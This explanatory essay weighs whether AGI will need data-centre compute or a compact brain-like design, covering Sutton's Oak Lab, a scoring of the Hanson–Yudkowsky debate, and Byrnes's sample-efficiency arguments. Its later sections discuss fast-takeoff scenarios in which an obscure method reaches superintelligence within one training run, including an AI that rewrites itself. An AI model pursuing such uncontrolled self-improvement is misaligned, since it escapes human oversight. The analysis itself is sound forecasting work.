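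LLMs learn from text that people wrote for other people. Unlike with Cyc, no AI researcher had to work out how to express that knowledge as rules. LLMs thus support the lesson in its original form, which was about researchers' knowledge of a domain, but they don't show that computation can replace human knowledge in general.

Rogers goes further and argues that scaling has increased the dependence on handcrafted knowledge. Researchers used to write hundreds of patterns by hand. Now they test which selections of text raise a model's scores, which she likens to replacing each pattern with hundreds of examples. Rogers adds in her March 2026 slides that text written by models can teach form, such as what a summary looks like, but not new content. This is convincing for history or local news, but less so for mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can confirm something that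 no person wrote down.

Sutton's more basic objection is that a language model has no goal and no ground truth. It predicts what a person would say next, not what will happen in the world, so its ordinary use can't give it feedback that it was wrong. Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable start. The model gets some answers right and can then learn from rewards. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics involves working out consequences, whereas a machine has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

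Patel also raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could work out alone how to find a seal, make the bait and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called such learning "a small thing" on top of trial and error. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence. Hanson would say they were still far from it, because squirrels can't accumulate a culture.

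In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel still argued that imitation learning complements reinforcement learning. For language, the evidence favours him so far, since models need to train on human text before they can learn much from rewards.

Sutton narrowed his claim in a speech in June 2026. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his argument that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the good ones, and that ordinary generative AI produces variations without evaluating them. He exempted systems that can check their results, including AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code. The Context (2026) replied that this concedes the main point, because if a language model can make discoveries with an external judge, it is a powerful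 source of variations rather than a dead end. That seems right, though it leaves open how many kinds of work have a reliable judge.

### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed left Carmack's company to found Oak Lab. In BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". The lab wants to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Its algorithms learn from data as it arrives, without storing or replaying it.

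The reasoning starts from Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large for any agent to learn in advance. For example, a new employee has to find out what their particular clients like, and no training set contains that. An agent that keeps learning needs to know its own part of the world well and can ignore most of the rest. If this works, the agent would need far less data than an LLM.

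*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by Sutton, lists three special features of the design. Every component learns all the time. Each weight has its own learning speed, which the system also learns. The agent also continually builds abstractions in five steps. It constructs a feature of its situation, such as being near a door, and sets itself the task of bringing that feature about. It then learns a way of acting that does so, learns a model of what follows from acting that way, and uses the model to plan. This lets the agent plan in large steps, such as leaving the building, instead of single movements. The design amounts to a few principles with no facts about doors or buildings, although Sutton calls the architecture "rather meaty".

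Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that Sutton, in a talk the same month, conceded that nobody can build the full design yet and that AGI may be 5, 10 or even 20 years away. One obstacle is that networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes Sutton calling this "totally curable".

The 20-watt power target is extremely ambitious. An H100 does at most about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, so at the same efficiency 20 watts would provide about 3 × 10^13. An agent that used and adjusted all trillion weights at every step would need about 6 × 10^12 operations per step. It could take at most five steps a second, and far fewer in practice, because fetching the weights from memory would use most of the power. The lab would need new chips, or an agent that uses only a small part of its network at once.

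Sutton, the best-known advocate of computation, now thinks the field lacks ideas. His plan moves him closer to the first of the three hypotheses about AGI, that a few insights would let it run on modest hardware. But Oak Lab is new and has not yet shown an agent with broad abilities, so its existence is evidence of what Sutton believes rather than of what AGI requires.

### Architecture or content?

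Training one architecture on different text is a simple test of where a language model's abilities come from. After three minutes of training on a megabyte of Shakespeare, *nanoGPT* produces mock-Elizabethan dialogue. With web pages, the same code produces a small GPT-2. In Hanson's terms, the architecture stays the same while the content accounts for what each model can do. Patel and Han's experiments support this, since newer text helped small models more than newer training recipes did.

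Yet much of this content was available for years before any program could make good use of it. LSTMs could be trained on the same web pages but learned less from them than transformers did. Yudkowsky was therefore partly right, because architecture determined how much of the content a system could learn.

LLMs also do well on the random-string test that he used against Cyc. A language model starts with no meaningful names. Its tokens are arbitrary numbers, and Karpathy remarks that they might as well be different emoji. The model learns how words relate to one another entirely from the text.

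On balance, LLMs support Hanson's view of where ability comes from and Yudkowsky's view of how a machine can acquire it. Almost everything that distinguishes a leading model from its untrained network is content that many millions of people accumulated over centuries. But the model acquired that content from ordinary writing, through a general learning program whose core one person can write.

As developers use more reinforcement learning, models get more of their skill from problems they have solved themselves, as AlphaGo Zero did. If this experience replaced human text altogether, a model's skill would depend more on its learning method and less on content inherited from people.

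## How do defenders of a compact design answer this evidence?

In 2023 a reviewer on the forum LessWrong scored the predictions from the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky against what had happened since. Hanson came out slightly ahead, largely because Yudkowsky had underrated computing power. Defenders of a compact design reply that heavy computing reflects the limits of researchers, that simple networks turned out to be remarkably general, and that the human brain shows how little a mind needs.

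### Scoring the debate

The reviewer judged a single collection, the debate and its follow-ups from 2008 to 2013, to avoid hand-picking good or bad predictions. Most of the chosen claims appeared more than once in the text and had strong evidence for or against them by the time of the review. For each claim, the reviewer asked whether the next fifteen years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

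| Question | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before working simulations of scanned human brains? | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI carry over to others? | Hanson |
| How much does computing power matter? | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Unclear |
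| Will progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | Depends on the reading |

Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, although he couldn't rule out a large agency using huge amounts of hardware from the start. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000. The reviewer thought the improvements of those years nearly always depended on this growth.

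One commenter disagreed, arguing that modern chips sent back to 2008 might have helped people invent the transformer, but that the transformer paper alone would have let them make a lot of progress on the hardware they had. The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues count against this, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute and would have been far smaller on 2008 machines, though people with the paper would at least have known what hardware to buy.

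Whether AI systems can share what they learn matters because a small project can pull ahead only if others can't easily copy its gains. Yudkowsky had argued that two AIs that each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect think in different languages. The reviewer answered that nearly everyone now uses the same architecture, that engineers routinely reuse networks trained for one task in another, and that averaging the weights of two related networks can combine what they have learned.

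Several commenters thought this verdict was wrong. Averaging two networks generally works only when they share a starting point and early training, which most large language models don't. Developers mostly train each new model from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Others replied that hobbyists were already copying GPT-4's skills into smaller models by training them on its answers. Hanson seems right about methods, which spread quickly through papers and code. Learned content spreads too, but mostly through text that one model writes and another is trained on, so Yudkowsky was partly right that it would be hard for machines to exchange thoughts directly.

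The question about insights was the hardest to score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as a hundred or so small improvements on GPT-3, which seems to fit Hanson's view. A commenter objected that the transformer was a simple idea and that most of the difference between the two models was compute. The reviewer also pointed out that a machine based on few insights can still be complicated, just as rockets are complicated even though a handful of principles are enough to steer one.

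### A limit of researchers or of computers?

In late 2021 Yudkowsky discussed this with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. He granted that many of the interesting recent results had come from using huge amounts of compute, and that if AGI arrived soon it would probably arrive the same way. But he denied that this was a basic fact about computer science. He attributed it to the limited abilities of researchers, who on this view use data centres because they don't understand intelligence well enough to do without them.

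Yudkowsky added that researchers' limits are also facts, and often stable ones. If these limits are stable, the first AGI will come from a data centre, even if a program that nobody has found could in principle run on a desktop. The reply therefore defends the possibility of a compact design but not the basement scenario, which was a forecast of what people would do.

The claim that a compact design is possible is very hard to test. However much compute people use, someone can say that cleverer people would have used less. A proof that general intelligence requires a certain amount of computation would settle the matter, but none exists. The best available evidence is how the compute requirement changes once people understand a method well. It fell a long way in chess and Go, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but better learning methods for language models have produced only modest savings at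 small scale, which doesn't fit it. AI systems that do research will eventually provide a better test. If systems much better at research than people search for years and still need data centres, human stupidity will no longer be a good explanation for the compute requirement.

Yudkowsky also rejected the usual way of estimating how much compute AGI needs, which is to take the human brain as a guide, as a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy did. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a transcript of one of their conversations, he gives a version of this estimate with 3 × 10^14 parameters and 10^13 steps of 10^16 operations each. That comes to 10^29 operations, about 5,000 times what it took to train GPT-4.

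He compared the method to estimating an AI's electricity use from what a person eats. People know enough about both to see that the two are unrelated, and he expected anyone who understood general intelligence to see the same about compute. He said he had specific ideas for building AGI without just adding more layers to a network, but he wouldn't describe them, because publishing them would be dangerous if they were right and would prove nothing if they were wrong.

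Ngo answered that learning the details had moved him in the opposite direction. He had once been persuaded by how suddenly humans outgrew other animals. He then concluded that much of the jump came from culture, which would not appear suddenly for AIs trained in a world that already has it. Yudkowsky's objection also counts against his own earlier guess of the 2008 desktop, which he had based on how slowly neurons fire and how wastefully the brain must therefore compute. If biology is no guide to how much hardware an AGI needs, it can't show that the amount is small.

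Yudkowsky, when asked, could think of no particular predictions he had made between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. He accepted GPT-3 as some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who had come close to predicting it. But he was not convinced that a GPT scaled up to the size of a brain would match a person.

By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for an international limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. The LessWrong reviewer found this odd for someone who thinks algorithms are what matter, since a ban on big clusters would push researchers towards better algorithms. Yudkowsky's proposal in *Time* magazine partly addresses this objection, because the limit would fall over the years as training methods became more efficient. He evidently thought that large clusters were the nearest danger and that smaller ones would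 become dangerous later.

### Had Yudkowsky predicted something like GPT-3?

In another of the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 was evidence against Hanson, who had expected an AI to need separate training in many domains. One fairly simple network had learned to write code, translate and answer questions. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no cortex for designing cars, yet they design cars. He concluded that he had not gone far enough in his disagreement with Hanson, because GPT-3 was simpler than the designs he had in mind and generalized more widely.

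The reviewer did not find the remark about car design in the collected debate. Yudkowsky did say there that no AI would match people at a job such as biology research without a whole mind that could learn many other jobs too. He compared a mind with only one such skill to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. If he is right, a capable AI will have broad abilities, but its design could still be simple or complex.

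Yudkowsky's 2002 paper had taken a clearer position on simplicity, but it was wrong. It called for many specialised parts and treated neural networks as tools rather than as a basis for a mind. So GPT-3 is better evidence for a simple general learner than for anything Yudkowsky had described. It is also awkward for Hanson, who had admired Cyc partly for its many integrated pieces of hand-written knowledge. Of the three hypotheses about AGI, GPT-3 favours a simple learner that needs vast compute over both a modest machine and many accumulated parts. Defenders of short code can fairly cite it, but it doesn't support the claim that small hardware is enough, because its breadth came from training at a scale that few organizations could then afford.

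### The brain as an existence proof

Defenders of small hardware need a different example, and the obvious one is the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most developed recent case of this kind. Steven Byrnes trained as a physicist and studies the brain's algorithms as a research fellow at Astera. He expects superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, to come from a different sort of AI that learns more as the brain does, and he doesn't expect LLMs ever to reach it.

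His argument begins with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random and consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The whole design has to fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet without further changes to that design, people invented farming, science and rockets, which the African savannah had not prepared them for.

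Nobody knows how the cortex does this. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers are for, and simulations based on them are still toy models. Byrnes reasons that if any of these theories were correct and complete, people could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to discover, and that LLMs make up for lacking it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

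The evidence that the cortex is uniform is fairly good. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an older LessWrong essay, describes a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as usual. Some blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues process the echoes with what would normally be visual cortex.

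According to the rival theory, from evolutionary psychology, the mind is a collection of specialized programs that evolved for tasks such as recognizing faces and choosing mates. The best evidence for this theory is that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone. But a brain that learned in the same way throughout would develop much the same layout if the eyes and ears always connected to the same places.

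The uniformity of the cortex is better evidence for short code than for small hardware. If the cortex repeats one circuit 100 million times, its design could be simple but still need a large machine to run. The essay on universal learning counted the success of deep learning as evidence for its view, since deep learning also applies a simple procedure to a very large network.

### The brain in numbers

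Byrnes guesses that an AGI as capable and fast as a person would need roughly one gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for the LLMs of 2022. He cites 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A gaming card performing 10^14 operations a second would need about six years to complete that training. Ten H100s would need about 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he expects training to take in practice.

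*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 reply to Byrnes, collects many of the figures needed to compare a person with an LLM. The estimate of a person's lifetime compute comes from a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*.

| | A person | A leading LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe before learning | A genome of about 750 megabytes, at most 75 of them useful by Yudkowsky's estimate | Core code of some tens of kilobytes |
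| Adjustable connections | About 150 trillion synapses | 671 billion weights (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Language | About 100 million words by age 12 | 15 to 40 trillion tokens |
| Total information | About 2.4 × 10^15 bits through the eyes by age 12 | About 1.6 × 10^14 bits in 40 trillion tokens of text |
| Compute for learning | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) |

The genome supports Byrnes's case less than it first appears to. It shows that a short recipe for intelligence is possible, but the core code of an LLM is shorter still, even if only a megabyte of DNA describes the brain, as one commenter suggested. So the genome's size gives no reason to think that current methods are too complicated, or that a better one would run on less hardware. Neither Byrnes's version of the argument nor Yudkowsky's shows how much search it takes to find the recipe.

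The compute figures support his case better. Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion operations a second gives about 10^23 over thirty years, so 3 × 10^23 is plausible, though nobody knows how many operations a synapse is equivalent to. OpenAI used about that much to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the model wrote fluently but unreliably. If the estimate is roughly right, the brain achieves far more with the same amount of computation. By 2025, renting that much cost only about $200,000, so plenty of companies and universities could afford to build an AGI as efficient as a person if they knew how.

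The claim about the gaming card is much stronger than this. Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 is about a fifteenth of the lifetime estimate, and memory is a greater problem than arithmetic. A card with 32 gigabytes can hold about 64 billion weights at 4 bits each, but the brain has more than 2,000 times as many synapses. Byrnes's claim therefore depends on an AI being able to do without most of the detail in the brain. He gives the analogy of a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically but works as a simple switch. Others think the synapse count is too low a measure, because researchers needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron in detail. Neither argument is decisive, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction can't show that a desktop is enough.

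### Why do people need so little data?

An LLM is trained on at least 100,000 times as much language as a child hears. Byrnes takes such gaps as a sign that the brain learns in a much better way. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the difference has other causes, and that closing the rest of the gap will take more compute.

People use what they already know when they learn a new task. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent about seventeen years learning how objects move and what other people tend to do. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters by giving people a simple video game about climbing ladders and avoiding spikes. People normally finished it in under two minutes. When the experimenters disguised the objects, so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder, people took more than twenty minutes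 and moved almost at random. Most such changes hardly affected a learning program on a similar game, because it had started without any knowledge of objects such as ladders.

Children also learn from much more than words. By the essay's calculation, each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, a twelve-year-old has taken in about fifteen times as much information by sight as the largest open collections of training text contain. Byrnes pointed out in the comments that sight accounts for more than 99% of what the senses take in, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. So people's ability to learn quickly can't depend much on how much they see.

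The essay's next explanation is that the brain is large, because larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. The corrected scaling formula makes it possible to check how far this goes. Chinchilla's penalties for limited size and data add up to about 0.157. For a network with 150 trillion parameters, the size penalty falls to about 0.006, which leaves 0.151 for data:

2085.43 / D^0.3658 = 0.151, so D ≈ 210 billion tokens

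A transformer the size of a brain could therefore match Chinchilla with about a seventh of the text. That is still about 2,000 times as many words as a child hears, and even an infinitely large network would need nearly as many. The formula may not hold so far beyond the models it was fitted to. But it suggests that size explains only a small part of the gap between the number of words a transformer needs and the number a child needs. The better learning method that Byrnes expects could explain the rest.

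The essay agrees with him that current LLMs lack something found in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns to predict what its actions will lead to and then practises inside its own predictions. EfficientZero V2, one such program, averaged above the human baseline on 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each, and beat people on 15 of them. On Private Eye, a game that rewards long exploration, it scored 100 against about 70,000 for people. Such programs need less real experience because they do more computation on each piece of it, and the essay expects most further gains to work this way. It concludes that the code for training an AGI may fit in a few hundred lines, but that the training will take at least a thousand times more compute than the best gaming card can provide. It considers running the finished system on such a card more plausible than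 training it on one.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, by Gwern, proposes a way around this trade-off: train enormous networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, changing the weights in much larger steps than usual. Gwern thinks this could save both data and compute, and it would need no new architecture. If it works, the missing insight is about how to train existing kinds of network, which would support the case for designs with short code. However, such large networks would not fit easily on a desktop.

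Byrnes replied that his low figure for compute rests mainly on what he thinks the brain computes, and only a little on how much data it needs. He also proposed a fairer driving comparison, in which any existing learning program would get eighteen years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, and then thirty hours in a real car. He is confident that no such program would drive like a person, because otherwise a company would already have done it. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. Both agree that better learning methods exist, but they disagree about whether those methods will need less compute or more.

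### Would a new method start small?

Byrnes expects a brain-like method to stay obscure until shortly before it surpasses people. He thinks that once it does anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, whereas *AI 2027* forecasts millions. The change would take two years at most and might happen within a single training run. He doesn't think it requires an AI that rewrites itself, which was central to Yudkowsky's version, because he expects the decisive step to come before an AI is that good at research.

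In the most important reply, a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that someone will have an inefficient version of a new method before anyone has an efficient one. The inefficient version will need far more compute, so the companies with the largest clusters will be the first to make it useful. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with LLMs, which would make the change even more gradual.

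He pointed out that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. A guide of about thirty pages could explain much of how a modern LLM works, but developing one took years of research. He also thinks the brain looks much more complicated than an LLM. Even AlphaZero, which Byrnes cites as a program that quickly surpassed human level, probably needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled amateur's level to far beyond the best professionals.

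Another commenter drew a similar lesson from evolution, which keeps a change only if it is useful, or at least harmless, at the time. So if the brain's method combines, say, twenty innovations, each probably helped before the later ones arrived, and an AI with only some of them should also be of some use. The commenter admitted that one of the twenty might still account for most of the benefit. Someone else observed that people copying a finished design needn't follow evolution's order. If engineers copied a steam engine piece by piece, the copy might do nothing until they added the last piece.

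The same commenter suggested that rats may already have all the fundamental insights, and that the step to humans would then have mostly required growing and maintaining a larger brain. That would help Byrnes's case because the core would be old and simple. But it would also mean that scale is the reason people do science and rats don't, which is closer to Sutton's view than to the claim that a mind could run on a gaming card.

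Byrnes answered that half-finished versions will exist but won't impress anyone, because LLMs already do so much that a new method has to be nearly complete before it can do something they can't. This explains why outsiders might overlook a half-finished version, but not why its developers couldn't improve it by running it on more hardware. He also doubts that imitation would help. A person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas an LLM learns to say the same thing in the same situation.

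In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes added a historical argument. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and the data, better core algorithms have made LLM training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018. He infers that researchers soon get close to the limit of a given approach, so a new approach would also mature quickly. He calls the analogy weak evidence. Even if it holds, it supports a fast transition more than it supports AGI on a small machine, because by this account LLMs also matured quickly and still needed data centres.

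On balance, Greenblatt has the stronger argument. Most of the successes in games and language first appeared on large machines and later needed less compute, and researchers with a promising but inefficient method would have good reason to try it on the biggest cluster they could get. Byrnes's argument requires the brain's method to be an exception that large amounts of hardware can't help until it is almost finished. That is possible, but his evidence about the cortex doesn't show it.

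### What has changed since 2025

Byrnes said that people would find out "quite soon" whether LLMs could reach superintelligence, and some of his arguments are already dated. Since then, he has put the most stress on continual learning, the ability to acquire new skills and knowledge without losing old ones. People do this all their lives, whereas an LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, from March 2026, he argues that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it. If an LLM did keep learning, the learning would come from a program that repeatedly gathers data and adjusts the weights, not from anything the model had copied.

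Even if that is true, it may not be much of an obstacle, since developers are free to write such a program. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues propose a method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) but still call the problem "a fundamental challenge", wording they kept in their August revision.

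Critics often say that if a much better kind of AI existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes answered in 2025 that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, despite a million-dollar prize, but the proof might still turn out to be elegant. Mathematics has since moved faster than the search for a better kind of AI, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the conjecture.

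The AI-assisted proof supports Byrnes in one respect. Talented people can fail to solve a problem for more than a century even though it has a solution, so decades of failure to understand the cortex don't show that there is nothing simple to find. But the proof weakens two other claims he had made, that the power of LLMs comes almost entirely from imitating human text and that it has a natural ceiling at what people already know, because AI has now helped to prove something that nobody knew how to prove. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check each step. Byrnes's own example of what AGI should do was to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, though a commenter noted that hardly any people could do that either.

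Byrnes also predicted that LLMs would help find the next kind of AI only in the way that search engines and software libraries do. That is harder to believe now that LLMs contribute to famous proofs. If large AI systems discover the brain's method, a compact AGI could still follow, but the world would already have powerful AI and the data centres to run it. The owners of those data centres would probably learn of the method first. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and wrote that he wasn't sure he even cared, because he was worried about the world after the discovery, whoever made it.
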